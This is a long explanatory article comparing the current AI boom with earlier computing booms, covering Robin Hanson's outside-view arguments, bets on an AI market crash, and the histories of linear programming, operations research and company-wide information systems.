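# Whether earlier booms in computing predict the course of modern AI

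## What the comparison with past computing booms claims

Since the late 1940s, companies, governments and universities have adopted one computing tool after another with high hopes, tried it on a wide range of problems, and then settled on a narrower use. This happened with linear programming (a method for finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints), company-wide information systems, expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules supplied by human experts), and the statistical prediction methods that came before deep learning. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, underlies today's language models. These models learn to predict text and then, with further training, to follow instructions and use tools. Some commentators expect them to go through the same boom and bust, with a fast rise in expectations and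 spending followed by a fall in either or both. Others reply that the technology has changed in ways that make the older history a poor guide.

### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This Time Isn't Different* that booms of excitement about automation have come "every few decades for centuries". In each one, many people say that machines are about to put everyone out of work, but machines continue to displace workers at the same slow, fairly steady rate as before. Hanson expects the same of the present boom.

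Hanson writes partly from experience. Around 1983 he read an article by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, gave up a physics doctorate at Chicago and went to California to work on AI at Lockheed, the aerospace company. By about 1986 he was disillusioned enough to write a parable. In it, a prospector finds a gold nugget in the hills, and the king funds a centre for gold research. Its staff buy bulldozers and take them to a field that is easy to drive on and close to the freeway. Nobody finds much, and the king eventually stops paying. Hanson adds in a postscript that there really was gold in the hills, and still is; his complaint was that people were digging in the wrong place.

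Robin Hanson attributes booms largely to demonstrations. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019 by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, he listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, as well as the one then under way. He said the main evidence people offered each time was demonstrations: "Look at these demos. These demos are so cool." He did not deny that they were impressive, but he objected to inferring from success at one task that a program could do all tasks. In the 1960s, he said, people thought a program that could play chess must be smart enough for anything, because they had not yet appreciated how varied other tasks were. In his view, someone with long experience of AI research can look at a success such as AlphaGo, the program that beat champion players of the board game Go, and list the simplifying assumptions that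 made the problem tractable.

Hanson's list of booms is too loose for his argument. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he described a boom roughly every 30 years, in the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and 90s, and the 2010s, with an earlier burst of worry about machines and jobs in the 1820s. The 2019 list omits the 1910s and the 1980s, even though the 1980s boom drew Hanson himself into the field. The 1910s and 1930s are also only 20 years apart. He says computers became substantially active only in the 1950s, so the earliest booms were talk about machinery in general and included no AI research. His list shows a pattern of public excitement about automation. Whether the performance of computing tools follows the same pattern is a separate question that requires looking at the tools.

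He also said the boom of the 2010s was near its end, or at least past its peak. The Future of Life Institute published that episode on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The outside view and its reference class

Hanson takes what forecasters call an outside view, predicting from how similar cases turned out without using the details of the present one. An inside view uses those details. He gives an example from research on planning, in which people designing a school curriculum relied on what they knew of their own project and would have done better to look at the track record of earlier projects. He makes the same point about projects costing more than a billion dollars, which typically run late and over budget even though their planners know a great deal about them.

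A forecaster's reference class is the set of past cases they count as similar to the present one. In the 2022 interview, Hanson used his to make a rough estimate. If people have forecast imminent upheaval five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right this time is "maybe no more than one in five". Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for such runs, gives a somewhat lower figure. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2), or one in seven after five failures. Hanson added that one in five could still be big enough to deserve attention, so even his own argument leaves a substantial chance that this boom is the exception.

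The conclusion depends on which cases go into the reference class. Asya Bergal, who interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, objected that other outside views, built on other modelling choices, reach other conclusions. One of them extrapolates the growth of computing power to estimate when it will suffice for some set of powerful abilities. Hanson answered that computing power alone had proved a bad guide, since by his reckoning machines had long since passed the computing power of a cockroach's brain and still could not do what a cockroach does. He then proposed an outside view of the experts themselves, based on how often insiders who see radical potential in their own field and invite others to fund it turn out to be right. Neither he nor Bergal had a figure for this. The reliability of any reference class depends on how alike its members are, and Hanson granted one main exception to relying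 on past experience, which is that it stops being relevant if the "regime" changes and researchers no longer face similar problems with similar tools and incentives.

### "This time is different"

A "this time is different" argument claims that the present case has some feature that makes past cases a poor guide to it. The phrase owes much of its popularity to *This Time Is Different* (2009), a history of eight centuries of financial crises by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They used it to describe the belief, common before a crash, that the old rules of valuation no longer apply.

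Because of that origin the label sounds like an accusation, but such an argument can be right, and it deserves an answer on the feature it names. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, worked through four of them in a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*:

- Ford cited an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson replied that the figure came mainly from the two researchers' subjective labelling of 70 kinds of job as automatable or not.
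- Ford pointed to stagnant median wages and a falling share of income going to labour. Economists had other explanations for both, as Ford himself admitted.
- Ford noted how fast hardware prices were falling, so that computers might displace many jobs at once. They had been falling for 70 years, Hanson answered, while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady.
- Ford gave most of his space to demonstrations such as self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-show program Watson. Several generations had seen advances just as impressive, in Hanson's judgement.

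The hardware reply recurs in *This Time Isn't Different*, where Hanson responds to the claim that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data set the present apart by noting that most earlier booms had all of these too. This is a fair answer to someone who only names the trends, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a quantity that has grown through every boom has now passed a critical level. To answer that argument, Hanson must also assume that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over, so that no single level matters much.

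Some claims that AI differs from earlier booms are only first impressions. The economist Chad Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, that he goes back and forth, because automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution but this kind "feels a little different". Turning that impression into an argument requires naming a feature of AI that earlier booms lacked and that is relevant to how they ended.

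Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that if investors saw a real break coming, they would bid up whatever they expected to profit from it, but that over the preceding ten years the prices of technology firms had moved less than in the internet boom of the 1990s. The most direct test of the new text and image generators was whether customers would pay for them. Hanson had a bet on this with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), on whether OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The models brought in at least that much, and Hanson lost. The loss counts against him on a measure he had chosen himself, but it is weak evidence about jobs, since he had also remarked that a billion dollars is tiny beside the world economy, and a product can bring in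 many times that amount without putting large numbers of people out of work.

### Overextension

People discussing hype tend to conflate two complaints, that people expected too much of a tool and that they used it in the wrong places. The second is overextension, which means using a tool on problems that lack the conditions it needs to work. A method may need large amounts of clean data, a goal that can be written as a formula, or rules that don't change from year to year. A method that does well under the right conditions wastes money without them.

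*This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a 2016 post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, forecast the end of the deep-learning boom of that time. It described "fashion-induced overuse" of costly new methods on smaller problems that suited them badly. A commenter on a LessWrong page for the post sketched how this happens. Someone discovers a trick that solves a problem nobody could handle before. People then try it on everything else the old methods had failed at, including problems that only look related, and the more enthusiastic among them promise results in advance. This can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, because the limits of a new tool are unknown at the start and trying it widely is one way to find them. The damage comes from promising results before trying the tool and from carrying on after the trials have failed.

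Overextension and a bust can occur separately. Firms can waste money for years on a method that doesn't suit their problems while overall spending on it rises, and a tool that suits its task well can lose funding because credit tightens.

### Four meanings of "bust"

People who say that a boom ended in a bust may have any of these events in mind:

- funding falls, as investors, companies or governments cut what they spend on the tool;
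- the field loses standing, so that students and journals turn elsewhere and researchers avoid its name;
- forecasts of its effect on society fail, as when the predicted mass unemployment does not arrive;
- the tool falls out of use.

An AI winter, a period when funding for AI research and interest in it decline, combines the first two. Hanson's evidence from past booms consists mostly of failed social forecasts. When his podcast host thought he was predicting a slump in funding and published papers, he agreed that both might fall but pointed out that a lot of activity had continued through the earlier low points.

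Americans kept travelling and shipping goods by rail even after funding for railways collapsed in 1873. According to EconoFact, a site of explanatory articles on economics, railway companies had borrowed heavily to build new lines. When they had more bonds to sell than investors would buy, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed.

Anyone betting on a bust has to define one. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17 percent. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chip maker Nvidia. In a LessWrong discussion of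 the bet, a commenter argued in 2026 that the crash side could no longer win, because both AI companies had already passed the thresholds for both years. OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025. The terms don't cover share prices or profits, so investors in all three companies could lose half their money before the end of the year without it counting as a crash.

### What a past boom can be evidence about

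Someone who says AI will follow the earlier booms may be forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, how fast the economy will change, whether investors will profit, or whether human-level AI is near. Evidence for one of these forecasts often has little bearing on the others.

In *Digital Gods, Cardboard Brains, & the Coming AI Bust* (2026), the economist Brad DeLong makes two claims. He regards "conscious" chatbots as cardboard cutouts, and he expects a spectacular financial correction. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a company can grow rich on a program with no mind at all. Even a company with an excellent program can go bankrupt if it pays too much for its chips. DeLong bases his financial forecast on a separate argument that the AI companies' business models are unsustainable and financed by a circular flow of money around chips. A railway panic is relevant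 evidence about that forecast, whatever the chatbots can do.

Hanson's study of about 900 kinds of job in the United States from 1999 to 2019 is better evidence about the pace of economic change than his list of booms. He told the Future of Life Institute that automation had not sped up and that the same features of a job predicted how automated it was throughout the period. Jobs that became more automated showed no matching change in wages or in the number of workers. This is good evidence that no automation revolution took place in those twenty years, although many people had announced one, but it does not cover the language models that people now pay to use.

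Hanson's estimate for human-level AI also rests on evidence other than past booms. He used to ask experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, and he reported in 2015 that they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He called the survey small and informal and acknowledged that it might be misleading. The calculation also assumes that researchers can judge how far there is to go and that the rate of progress won't change.

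Past booms bear least directly on what AI systems can do, since anyone with access to a present system can test it. Hanson bases his argument about future systems on innovation in general. He told AI Impacts that most progress consists of many small steps, and that even the chart of the best locomotive of each year since about 1800 is fairly smooth. He also cited an analysis of AlphaGo in which the program's strength was off the trend when plotted against time, but on the trend when plotted against the computing resources it used. If this holds more widely, a boom in spending can speed up progress without breaking any trend that Hanson relies on, and abilities could arrive much sooner than projections based on time would suggest.

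Comparing booms requires the same facts about each. The first is what people promised and who they were, because a forecast in a sales brochure and one by the tool's inventor fail in different ways. The second is what the tool needed in order to work and where people pushed it beyond that. Without both facts, calling a tool overextended means only that it disappointed people. The third is what survived, whether as a product, a method or a habit of work under another name. The fourth is how long it all took, because a tool that disappoints for five years and then spreads for forty looks like a failure or a success depending on when someone writes its history.

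## Linear programming and operations research, 1947 to the 1980s

Operations research uses mathematical models to advise organisations on decisions. It began in Britain in the late 1930s, when scientists started advising the armed forces, and after the Second World War its practitioners moved into industry and government. Linear programming, which dates from 1947, became its best-known technique. Operations research lost standing as a profession while linear programming spread, so this history does not fit a simple story of boom and bust.

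### A worked example

A workshop makes two products. Each unit of the first earns 30 and takes two hours of machine time and one hour of labour. Each unit of the second earns 20 and takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours a week. If it makes x units of the first product and y of the second, its problem is to maximise 30x + 20y subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80, with neither x nor y below zero.

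On a graph, the plans within these limits form a four-sided region. Because the profit and the limits are all linear, at least one corner of the region is a best plan, so the manager only has to compare the four corners.

| Plan (x, y) | Total profit if x earns 30 | Total profit if x earns 15 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 0) | 1,500 | 750 |
| (20, 60) | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| (0, 80) | 1,600 | 1,600 |

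When x earns 30, the best plan is x = 20, y = 60, worth 1,800. The simplex method, the classic procedure for such problems, finds this plan by moving from corner to corner. It starts at (0, 0), goes to (50, 0) and then to (20, 60), and stops because both neighbouring corners are worse. Realistic problems have far too many corners to list, but the method usually visits only a small fraction of them. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of the method's inventor (2024) gives the general form as finding the smallest value of cx such that Ax = b and x ≥ 0, where x is now a list of quantities, c holds their costs, and A and b hold the constraints.

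If the profit on x falls from 30 to 15, the best plan jumps from x = 20, y = 60 to x = 0, y = 80. The old plan stays best as long as the profit on x is between 20 and 40, but just below 20 the workshop should drop the first product altogether. A manager who missed the fall to 15 and kept to the old plan would earn 1,500 instead of 1,600.

The manager can solve this problem because she has a single quantity to maximise, knows every number in the formulas, and knows that doubling output doubles both the profit and the hours. Some departures from linearity are easy to handle. If customers will take only 40 units of the second product at a profit of 20 each, and any further units earn 5 each, she can treat the less profitable units as a third product. The best plan then becomes x = 30, y = 40, worth 1,700. This method fails when later units earn more than earlier ones, as happens with economies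 of scale, because the solution would include the later units without the earlier ones. Linear programming also finds an exact optimum for whatever she enters, so it gives her no warning if the objective or a number is wrong.

### From military plans to oil refineries

The mathematician George Dantzig had become an expert in planning with desk calculators during the war, and in 1946 he was advising the comptroller of the US Air Force. Dantzig recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981) that colleagues challenged him to find a faster way to compute a "program", the military's word for a schedule of deployment, training and supply. Planners had no stated objective. They followed many ad hoc ground rules from their superiors, because they otherwise had no way to choose among an astronomical number of possible plans. By mid-1947 Dantzig had replaced the ground rules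 with a linear objective, and that summer he proposed the simplex method.

George Dantzig illustrated the difficulty of finding the best plan with the task of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are more than 10^100 possible assignments, too many for any computer to check one at a time. By 1981 an IBM mainframe running standard simplex software could find the best one in about a second.

The first sizeable test of the method was to find the cheapest diet that would meet a person's nutritional needs. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had used a clever shortcut to find one that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards computed the exact answer in the autumn of 1947. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with hand-operated calculators needed about 120 working days between them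 to solve it, or some 13 days each. The true minimum was $39.69, which was 24 cents, or 0.6 percent, below Stigler's figure. Exact optimisation therefore saved almost nothing over an economist's good judgement, but the clerks had shown that the method worked on a problem of that size.

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, so he set up a linear program to plan his own diet from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. To avoid hunger, he maximised fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the water in it. The optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data source listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt. After further rounds with two pounds of bran and two pounds of molasses, his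 wife took over the menus, using some ideas from the computer's lists, and he lost 22 pounds. A single wrong coefficient or missing constraint was enough to make the optimal plan absurd. Someone who has to eat the results notices such errors at once, but they may take years to show in a plan for a city or an air force.

When Dantzig first presented linear programming to the Econometric Society, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann answered for Dantzig: "If you have an application that satisfies the axioms, use it." He added that otherwise one should not. Dantzig later granted that Hotelling was right about the world, but held that linear inequalities could approximate most of the non-linear relations that planners meet in practice. Linearity was partly a concession to the computers of the time. *The Evolution of Computationally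 Practical Linear Programming*, from AMPL, reproduces an early set of postulates for the method, whose drafters said they chose them partly "with regard to the limitations of present day computational techniques".

Oil refining fit the axioms of linear programming well. A refiner mixes stocks of known cost and quality into fuels with fixed specifications, can treat many qualities of a blend as a weighted average of its parts, and wants the largest margin. In his retrospective *Linear Programming*, Dantzig dated the first commercial use to 1952, when Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Bob Mellon worked out the best blend of petroleum products for gasoline. Commercial uses soon eclipsed the military ones. Logistics was another early success. In the INFORMS oral history *George Dantzig*, he named the Berlin airlift and the diet problem as the first two applications that his colleagues solved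 by hand.

Linear programming software could handle 255 constraints in 1956 and about a thousand in the early 1960s, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) by Robert Bixby, a mathematician who has written and sold optimisation software since the 1980s. Programmers then extended the software to integer programming, which allows yes-or-no decisions as well as quantities. In the late 1960s British Petroleum used it to plan refinery investments, and the National Coal Board used it to choose which mines to close.

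Dantzig had hoped for more than this from the start. In 1948 he described a class of problems "just beyond the range of modern computing machinery" that extended from an individual's simple choices to the whole national economy (reproduced in Bixby, *Linear Programming*, 2022). Others were at least as ambitious. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast thinking machines in a November 1957 address to operations researchers, and in a 1958 article Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler counted mathematical decision methods among the technologies that would transform management.

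### Planning an air force

Dantzig's method did not solve the Air Force problem he had invented it for. In the preface to his 1963 textbook, which Cottle, Johnson and Wets quote in *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)*, he wrote that a theory must in the end be judged by whether it can solve the problems that gave rise to it. Eighteen years later he acknowledged that the original problem, planning and scheduling over time, was still unsolved.

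Part of the obstacle was size. A plan for a whole air force covers thousands of items and activities over many periods, and each period's decisions limit those of the next. Faster computers could help with the size of the problem, but they could not supply the missing objective. Dantzig remarked that a military commander asked for his goal will say it is to win the war. Pressed to be more explicit, a Navy man will say the way to win is to build battleships, and an Air Force general will say it is to build a great fleet of bombers. Both have substituted a means for the end, and an optimiser that maximised bombers would carry that mistake through the whole plan. In a later version of *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1983) added that real planning tends to be ad hoc because so many special-interest groups take part. These are a participant's recollections, not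 a study of particular plans, but they are more credible because they describe the limits of a method he invented and had every reason to present favourably.

Other parts of the US government had similar trouble. William Orchard-Hays, who had written the first commercial-grade linear programming software, reported growing dissatisfaction with large models. In *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, he cited surveys in which federal sponsors and users complained that they could not make proper use of the models their contractors delivered. The National Bureau of Standards, where Laderman's clerks had solved the diet problem thirty years earlier, held a workshop on the problem in April 1977, and Gass edited the proceedings, *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models*.

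### Modelling cities

In the 1960s American policy makers applied the planning methods of the missile and space programmes to cities. Von Hoffman describes how riots and the apparent failure of older programmes created a demand for sweeping solutions, although nobody knew quite how these methods would help the urban poor. San Francisco and Pittsburgh both commissioned computer models under a federal Community Renewal Program. The political scientist Garry Brewer wrote a critical book about both models, and DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, recommended it to the politicians, bureaucrats and consultants involved.

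The San Francisco model simulated the housing market and was not a linear program, so its failure is evidence against the wider ambitions of operations research, not against the simplex method. It depended on known coefficients even more than a linear program does. To forecast the effect of a renewal scheme, its builders needed to know how much landlords, developers and households would respond to changes in rents, and nobody had measured most of those responses. The city spent $500,000 on the model, then effectively abandoned it because it cost too much to run.

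*Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, a 1973 article by the planning scholar Douglass Lee, listed seven faults in such models. Lee blamed their poor results largely on their need for large amounts of data and on a complexity that their intended users could not understand. The models also attempted too much at once, gave answers too coarse for actual decisions, behaved in ways their builders had not intended, suffered from computational errors, and cost too much. He concluded that they had achieved none of their general goals, and that for each goal there was either a cheaper way to reach it or a more useful question to ask.

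Some modellers answered that the models were too large. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979), published in an engineering journal, conceded that the big models had produced few practical tools at great cost, but argued that modelling was useful when limited to one sector of a city. In effect, it proposed retreating to problems whose coefficients could be measured.

Bixby describes similar failures of optimisation in business and government in the 1970s but explains them differently. Money was widely available, and large planning applications were popular. Each took three to four years to build, and its developers had to be experts in computing, data, algorithms and modelling. The solvers were too slow for the linear problems and, in his word, a "disaster" on the integer ones. The result, he says, was disillusionment, much of which he thinks has lasted. He thinks the technology "just wasn't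 ready", which implies that better technology would have rescued the projects. If Lee was right, better technology would have changed little, because the planners lacked the data and were asking the wrong questions. Each diagnosis fits some of the cases. Airlines and manufacturers, which knew their costs, later solved problems like those they had failed to solve in the 1970s, but San Francisco's planners could not have predicted how landlords would behave even with a faster computer.

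### Ackoff's charge and the replies

Russell Ackoff helped build operations research as a profession. He was president of the Operations Research Society of America in 1956 and 1957 and co-wrote one of the first textbooks. But he began *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) by writing that "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried."

Ackoff put much of the blame on the universities. He argued that academic operations research had broken up the mix of disciplines the field began with, and had helped to scatter its practitioners within organisations and displace them. He also rejected the field's idea of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity as increasingly inappropriate. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee, 2003) quotes a long passage in which he said that operations research had won wide acceptance by the mid-1960s and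 had then put survival and respectability ahead of development. He held academics and the professional societies primarily responsible, and accepted a share of the blame because he had helped to start both.

Ackoff called the situations that managers face "messes". INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009), an obituary by the German operations researcher Heiner Müller-Merbach, quotes a 1972 address in which Ackoff complained that his colleagues murdered messes by reducing them to problems, and problems by reducing them to models. In the workshop example, the total of 1,800 is the best value of a formula, but whether it is the best outcome for the workshop depends on how customers would take a cut in the first product, whether the machine will last, and what the owner wants from the business. An analyst who leaves these out of the model has made the important choices before the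 optimisation begins.

Ackoff proposed a cure as well. As Niiniluoto (1984), in *Paradigms and problem-solving in operations research*, explains, his second paper of 1979 suggested that the field might recover if it adopted an alternative paradigm. The profession's answers differed in how much they conceded:

- Tomlinson (1981), in *Some dangerous misconceptions*, replied that operations research is about problems and not techniques. Some of its most spectacular successes came between 1937 and 1945, when it had no techniques of its own. This defends the founders' practice but leaves Ackoff's complaint about the universities standing.
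- *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, published in the American society's own journal in 1979, contained a warning close to his. If the field continued in the same directions, it might lose its identity and be absorbed into others.
- Sims (1981), in *The Practice of OR*, reported on what happened when he and his colleagues tried to follow Ackoff's suggestions, with particular attention to the obstacles in their way.

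According to INFORMS's obituary, Ackoff's criticism drew a limited response in the United States and much more attention in Britain. He stopped writing for the American journals in the late 1970s, apart from a "post mortem" in 1987. He wrote that by then he had not abandoned the field but "it abandoned me."

The forecast of absorption came true in at least one prominent place. *George B. Dantzig, operations research professor, dies at 90* (Stanford News, 2005) reports that Stanford's operations research department, which a colleague of Dantzig's called perhaps the best in the country, later became part of a department of management science and engineering. But it also reports that in 1975, four years before Ackoff pronounced the field dead, President Ford gave Dantzig the National Medal of Science for work that had come into wide use in logistics, scheduling and network optimisation. In 1980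 the mathematician László Lovász guessed that linear programming took up more of the world's computer time than any other mathematical problem, apart from database tasks such as sorting. Ackoff's charge is therefore wrong about the use of linear programming, though it holds up better as a criticism of the field's ambitions. He had wanted operations research to deal with social institutions and strategy, but linear programming spread mainly through refineries, factories and transport.

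### How the solvers improved

In the mid-1980s practitioners believed that linear programming software was about as good as it would get. Bixby could find no funding for research on it in 1987 and 1988, so he founded a company to sell his own solver, CPLEX. By then Narendra Karmarkar had revived interest in the subject with a 1984 paper on a method that moves through the interior of the region of feasible solutions, instead of along its edges as the simplex method does. AT&T tried to sell a system built on his work and largely failed. But researchers developed related methods that often beat the simplex method, and the competition led to more work on the simplex method too.

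Bixby measured how much faster linear programs could be solved in 2004 than in 1988. Better algorithms made them about 3,300 times faster and better machines about 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 5.3 million times. To isolate the effect of the software, he ran successive versions of CPLEX on a single computer, using a production-planning model with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds.

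Integer programming gained even more. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 models from industry and universities and found that software improvements alone had made solving them more than 29,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007. The largest improvement, a factor of ten, came in 1998, when the developers added about thirty years of published theory that commercial software had ignored. So some of the ideas that would end the period of disillusionment had already been published during much of it.

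These figures come from Bixby's measurements of his own products, and the figure of 3,300 compares one algorithm in 1988 with the fastest of three in 2004. Public benchmarks run by Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at an Arizona university, show comparable performance from rival solvers, though. Progress was also uneven. Bixby reported no significant gain from linear programming algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a threefold gain on large models in the seven years to 2022.

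Faster solvers and computers made some old applications practical. When American Airlines and US Air considered a merger in the 1990s, analysts had to evaluate the combined fleet quickly, and a new solver on new hardware cut each run from three or four hours to five minutes. Better data also helped. In the same decade, companies installed business software that routinely recorded stocks, orders and costs, so modellers could look up coefficients they would previously have had to collect. Companies now regularly solve linear programs with millions of variables and constraints, and practitioners regard linear programming as a solved problem. Reaching this stage took more than forty years from Dantzig's first proposal, and a historian writing in 1979 could reasonably have called the whole effort a disappointment.

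### Fitting the problem to the optimiser

The review *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be* presents *The Irrational Decision* (2026), by Benjamin Recht, who studies machine learning and optimisation at Berkeley, as a history of how people used optimisation to solve problems and also reshaped their problems to suit it. The reviewer finds this reshaping sensible up to a point, because people with a new tool should look for ways to use it. But once people have agreed on what to measure, any decision that departs from the optimiser's answer looks inferior by definition, and the real choice is what to measure.

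Optimisation needed a great deal of computing power and was also useful for designing faster computers, which created a feedback loop. Dantzig wrote that his group had arranged for the Pentagon to fund the development of computers in the late 1940s. In Recht's account, as Kun (2026) relates it, the argument for more funding used the 120 days of clerical work on the diet problem as a cost baseline. Optimisation later helped engineers design chips. Recht dates a new era to 1983, when Solomon Design Automation was founded with simulated annealing as its core technique. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts some that make it worse, but fewer as it goes on, so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre design. It is a different method from linear programming, so the feedback loop belongs to optimisation in general. *everything is a nail* suggests that some people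 expect AI to solve the problems of AI because they are extrapolating from what happened with chips.

Recht also gives conditions for using such methods. Success must have an unambiguous, quantifiable measure that stays stable over time, the people affected must agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, and someone must be able to express the problem as an optimisation. Neither the Air Force's plan nor San Francisco's met all of these conditions. Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, also stresses that the method suits problems with so little uncertainty that one answer is clearly best, and that people often deceive themselves by optimising a convenient substitute for what they want.

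Kun, a mathematician and programmer, largely agrees with the conditions but objects that they have almost nothing to do with computers. Recht's main examples of failure come from clinical trials, behavioural economics and public policy, and officials could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. This is a strong objection to the book's framing, and the early history of linear programming partly supports it, since a commander can treat bombers as a measure of victory without a computer. But nobody would have attempted to simulate San Francisco's housing market by hand, and the promise of computing power made such projects look feasible.

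Kun also objects that Recht's conditions do not guarantee success. He works on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Compilers have clear, measurable goals, such as speed and low memory use, but compiler writers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because a full optimisation would take too long to run.

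## Company-wide information systems, 1958 to the 1980s

In 1958 two business professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, named information technology in "Management in the 1980s", an article for the Harvard Business Review. They used the term for fast machines that process large amounts of data, mathematical methods for making decisions, such as linear programming, and computer programs that simulate human thinking. Companies already had some of the machines and mathematical methods, but programs that simulated thinking hardly existed outside research.

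According to the historian Thomas Haigh, Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to take over the decisions of middle managers, most of whom would disappear. Researchers would join the executives at the top, and together they would spend their time adjusting decision-making systems instead of settling individual cases. Large firms had recently delegated many decisions to their divisions, which Leavitt and Whisler saw as an unfortunate necessity that computers would remove. They pictured the upper part of the future company as a football balanced on top of the rest.

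The forecast assumed that middle managers mainly pass reports up and instructions down. If so, a computer that shows the figures directly to senior executives makes middle managers unnecessary.

Five years later, Leavitt (1963) answered the objection that managers had absorbed earlier technology by hiring experts, without changing how they themselves worked. In *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, he told an audience of training directors, "I think that this time it will be different." Chemists and physicists had changed companies' products, he argued, and industrial engineers had changed the work of people on hourly wages. But a computer could help with decisions in almost any part of a business, so he thought managers would no longer have a good excuse for relying on intuition. He said some of his colleagues disagreed "rather strenuously".

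This is a serious "this time is different" argument. Its weak point is the inference that, because a machine could in principle help with any decision, somebody knew how to program it to do so.

### The total system

Leavitt and Whisler's article appealed to corporate staff known as systems men, who designed forms, wrote procedure manuals and simplified clerical work. They wanted executives to treat them as experts in management. When their association surveyed members in 1,100 companies in 1959, about 80 percent of their departments handled manuals, forms and clerical methods, and only a few did more ambitious work. Haigh argues that computers could raise the systems men's status, provided that executives saw computers as a tool for managing the company and not as faster punch-card machines.

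In 1959 the consultant Charles Stein told a conference of the American Management Association about an "integrated management information system", which would meet all the information needs of every level of management. Over the next few years its promoters added the word "total". They usually drew the system as a pyramid:

- At the base, routine programs for payroll, invoicing and the like would record the details of each transaction.
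- In the middle, the system would turn these details into routine reports and analysis for day-to-day control.
- At the top, the system would make decisions that had belonged to middle managers, and mathematical models of the whole firm would let executives ask what would happen to profits if they changed a price or closed a plant.

Stein expected the models to show immediately how any department's decision would affect the company's goals, and so end office politics. James Gallagher, who wrote the first book on the subject in 1961, was more cautious. He thought a system that kept all managers completely informed was "perfectly possible", but he did not foresee one that ran the business automatically.

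Many people stood to gain from the idea of a company-wide information system. It gave systems men a reason to reorganise other people's departments and gave consultants a large project to advise on. IBM dominated ordinary data processing, so rivals such as RCA, General Electric and Univac promoted their computers as equipment for managers. Salesmen also liked that the benefits would appear in the overall quality of management, where nobody could measure them. The head of management information systems at General Electric argued that a system that could be justified by cost savings was not a true management information system.

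Disappointment with simpler uses of computers helped sell the total system. In 1963 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that two-thirds of large companies were failing to save money with their computers, and recommended using the machines for management instead of clerical work. Promoters of the total system were therefore offering a remedy for a failure, rather than extending a success to problems that looked similar, which is how such ideas usually spread.

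Promoters had one success to cite, SABRE, which IBM and American Airlines had built to let agents look up free seats and book them from a terminal. They presented it as proof that every company needed instant data. But an agent has to know whether a seat is free at that moment, while a vice-president planning next year's routes can wait for a weekly or monthly report.

### Why nobody built one

Haigh found no record of any major company completing a fully integrated, firm-wide system in the 1960s or 1970s. Companies announced plans and then gave the name to whatever they had. RCA, for example, applied it to a spare-parts inventory program that occasionally issued accounting reports. In 1966 the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers and reported that all were working on objectives for an eventual total system. None treated connecting its programs' inputs and outputs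 as a serious immediate goal or planned to put a terminal in its boardroom.

Part of the trouble was technical. Programs that share files depend on one another, so a small change in the format of one file can stop every program that reads it. Twenty programs form 190 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a total system would have linked every program in the company. The hardware was also inadequate. The most powerful computers of the 1950s could hold a simple program, some totals and a single record in fast memory, so a payroll might take ten or twenty runs through the tapes. Machines of the mid-1960s had disks and terminals but still fell far short of what the plans required.

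Designers also had trouble finding out what the system should contain. They planned to ask each manager, starting with the president, what information he needed. Managers could not give complete and exact answers, and the process would have taken so many years that the answers would have been out of date by the end.

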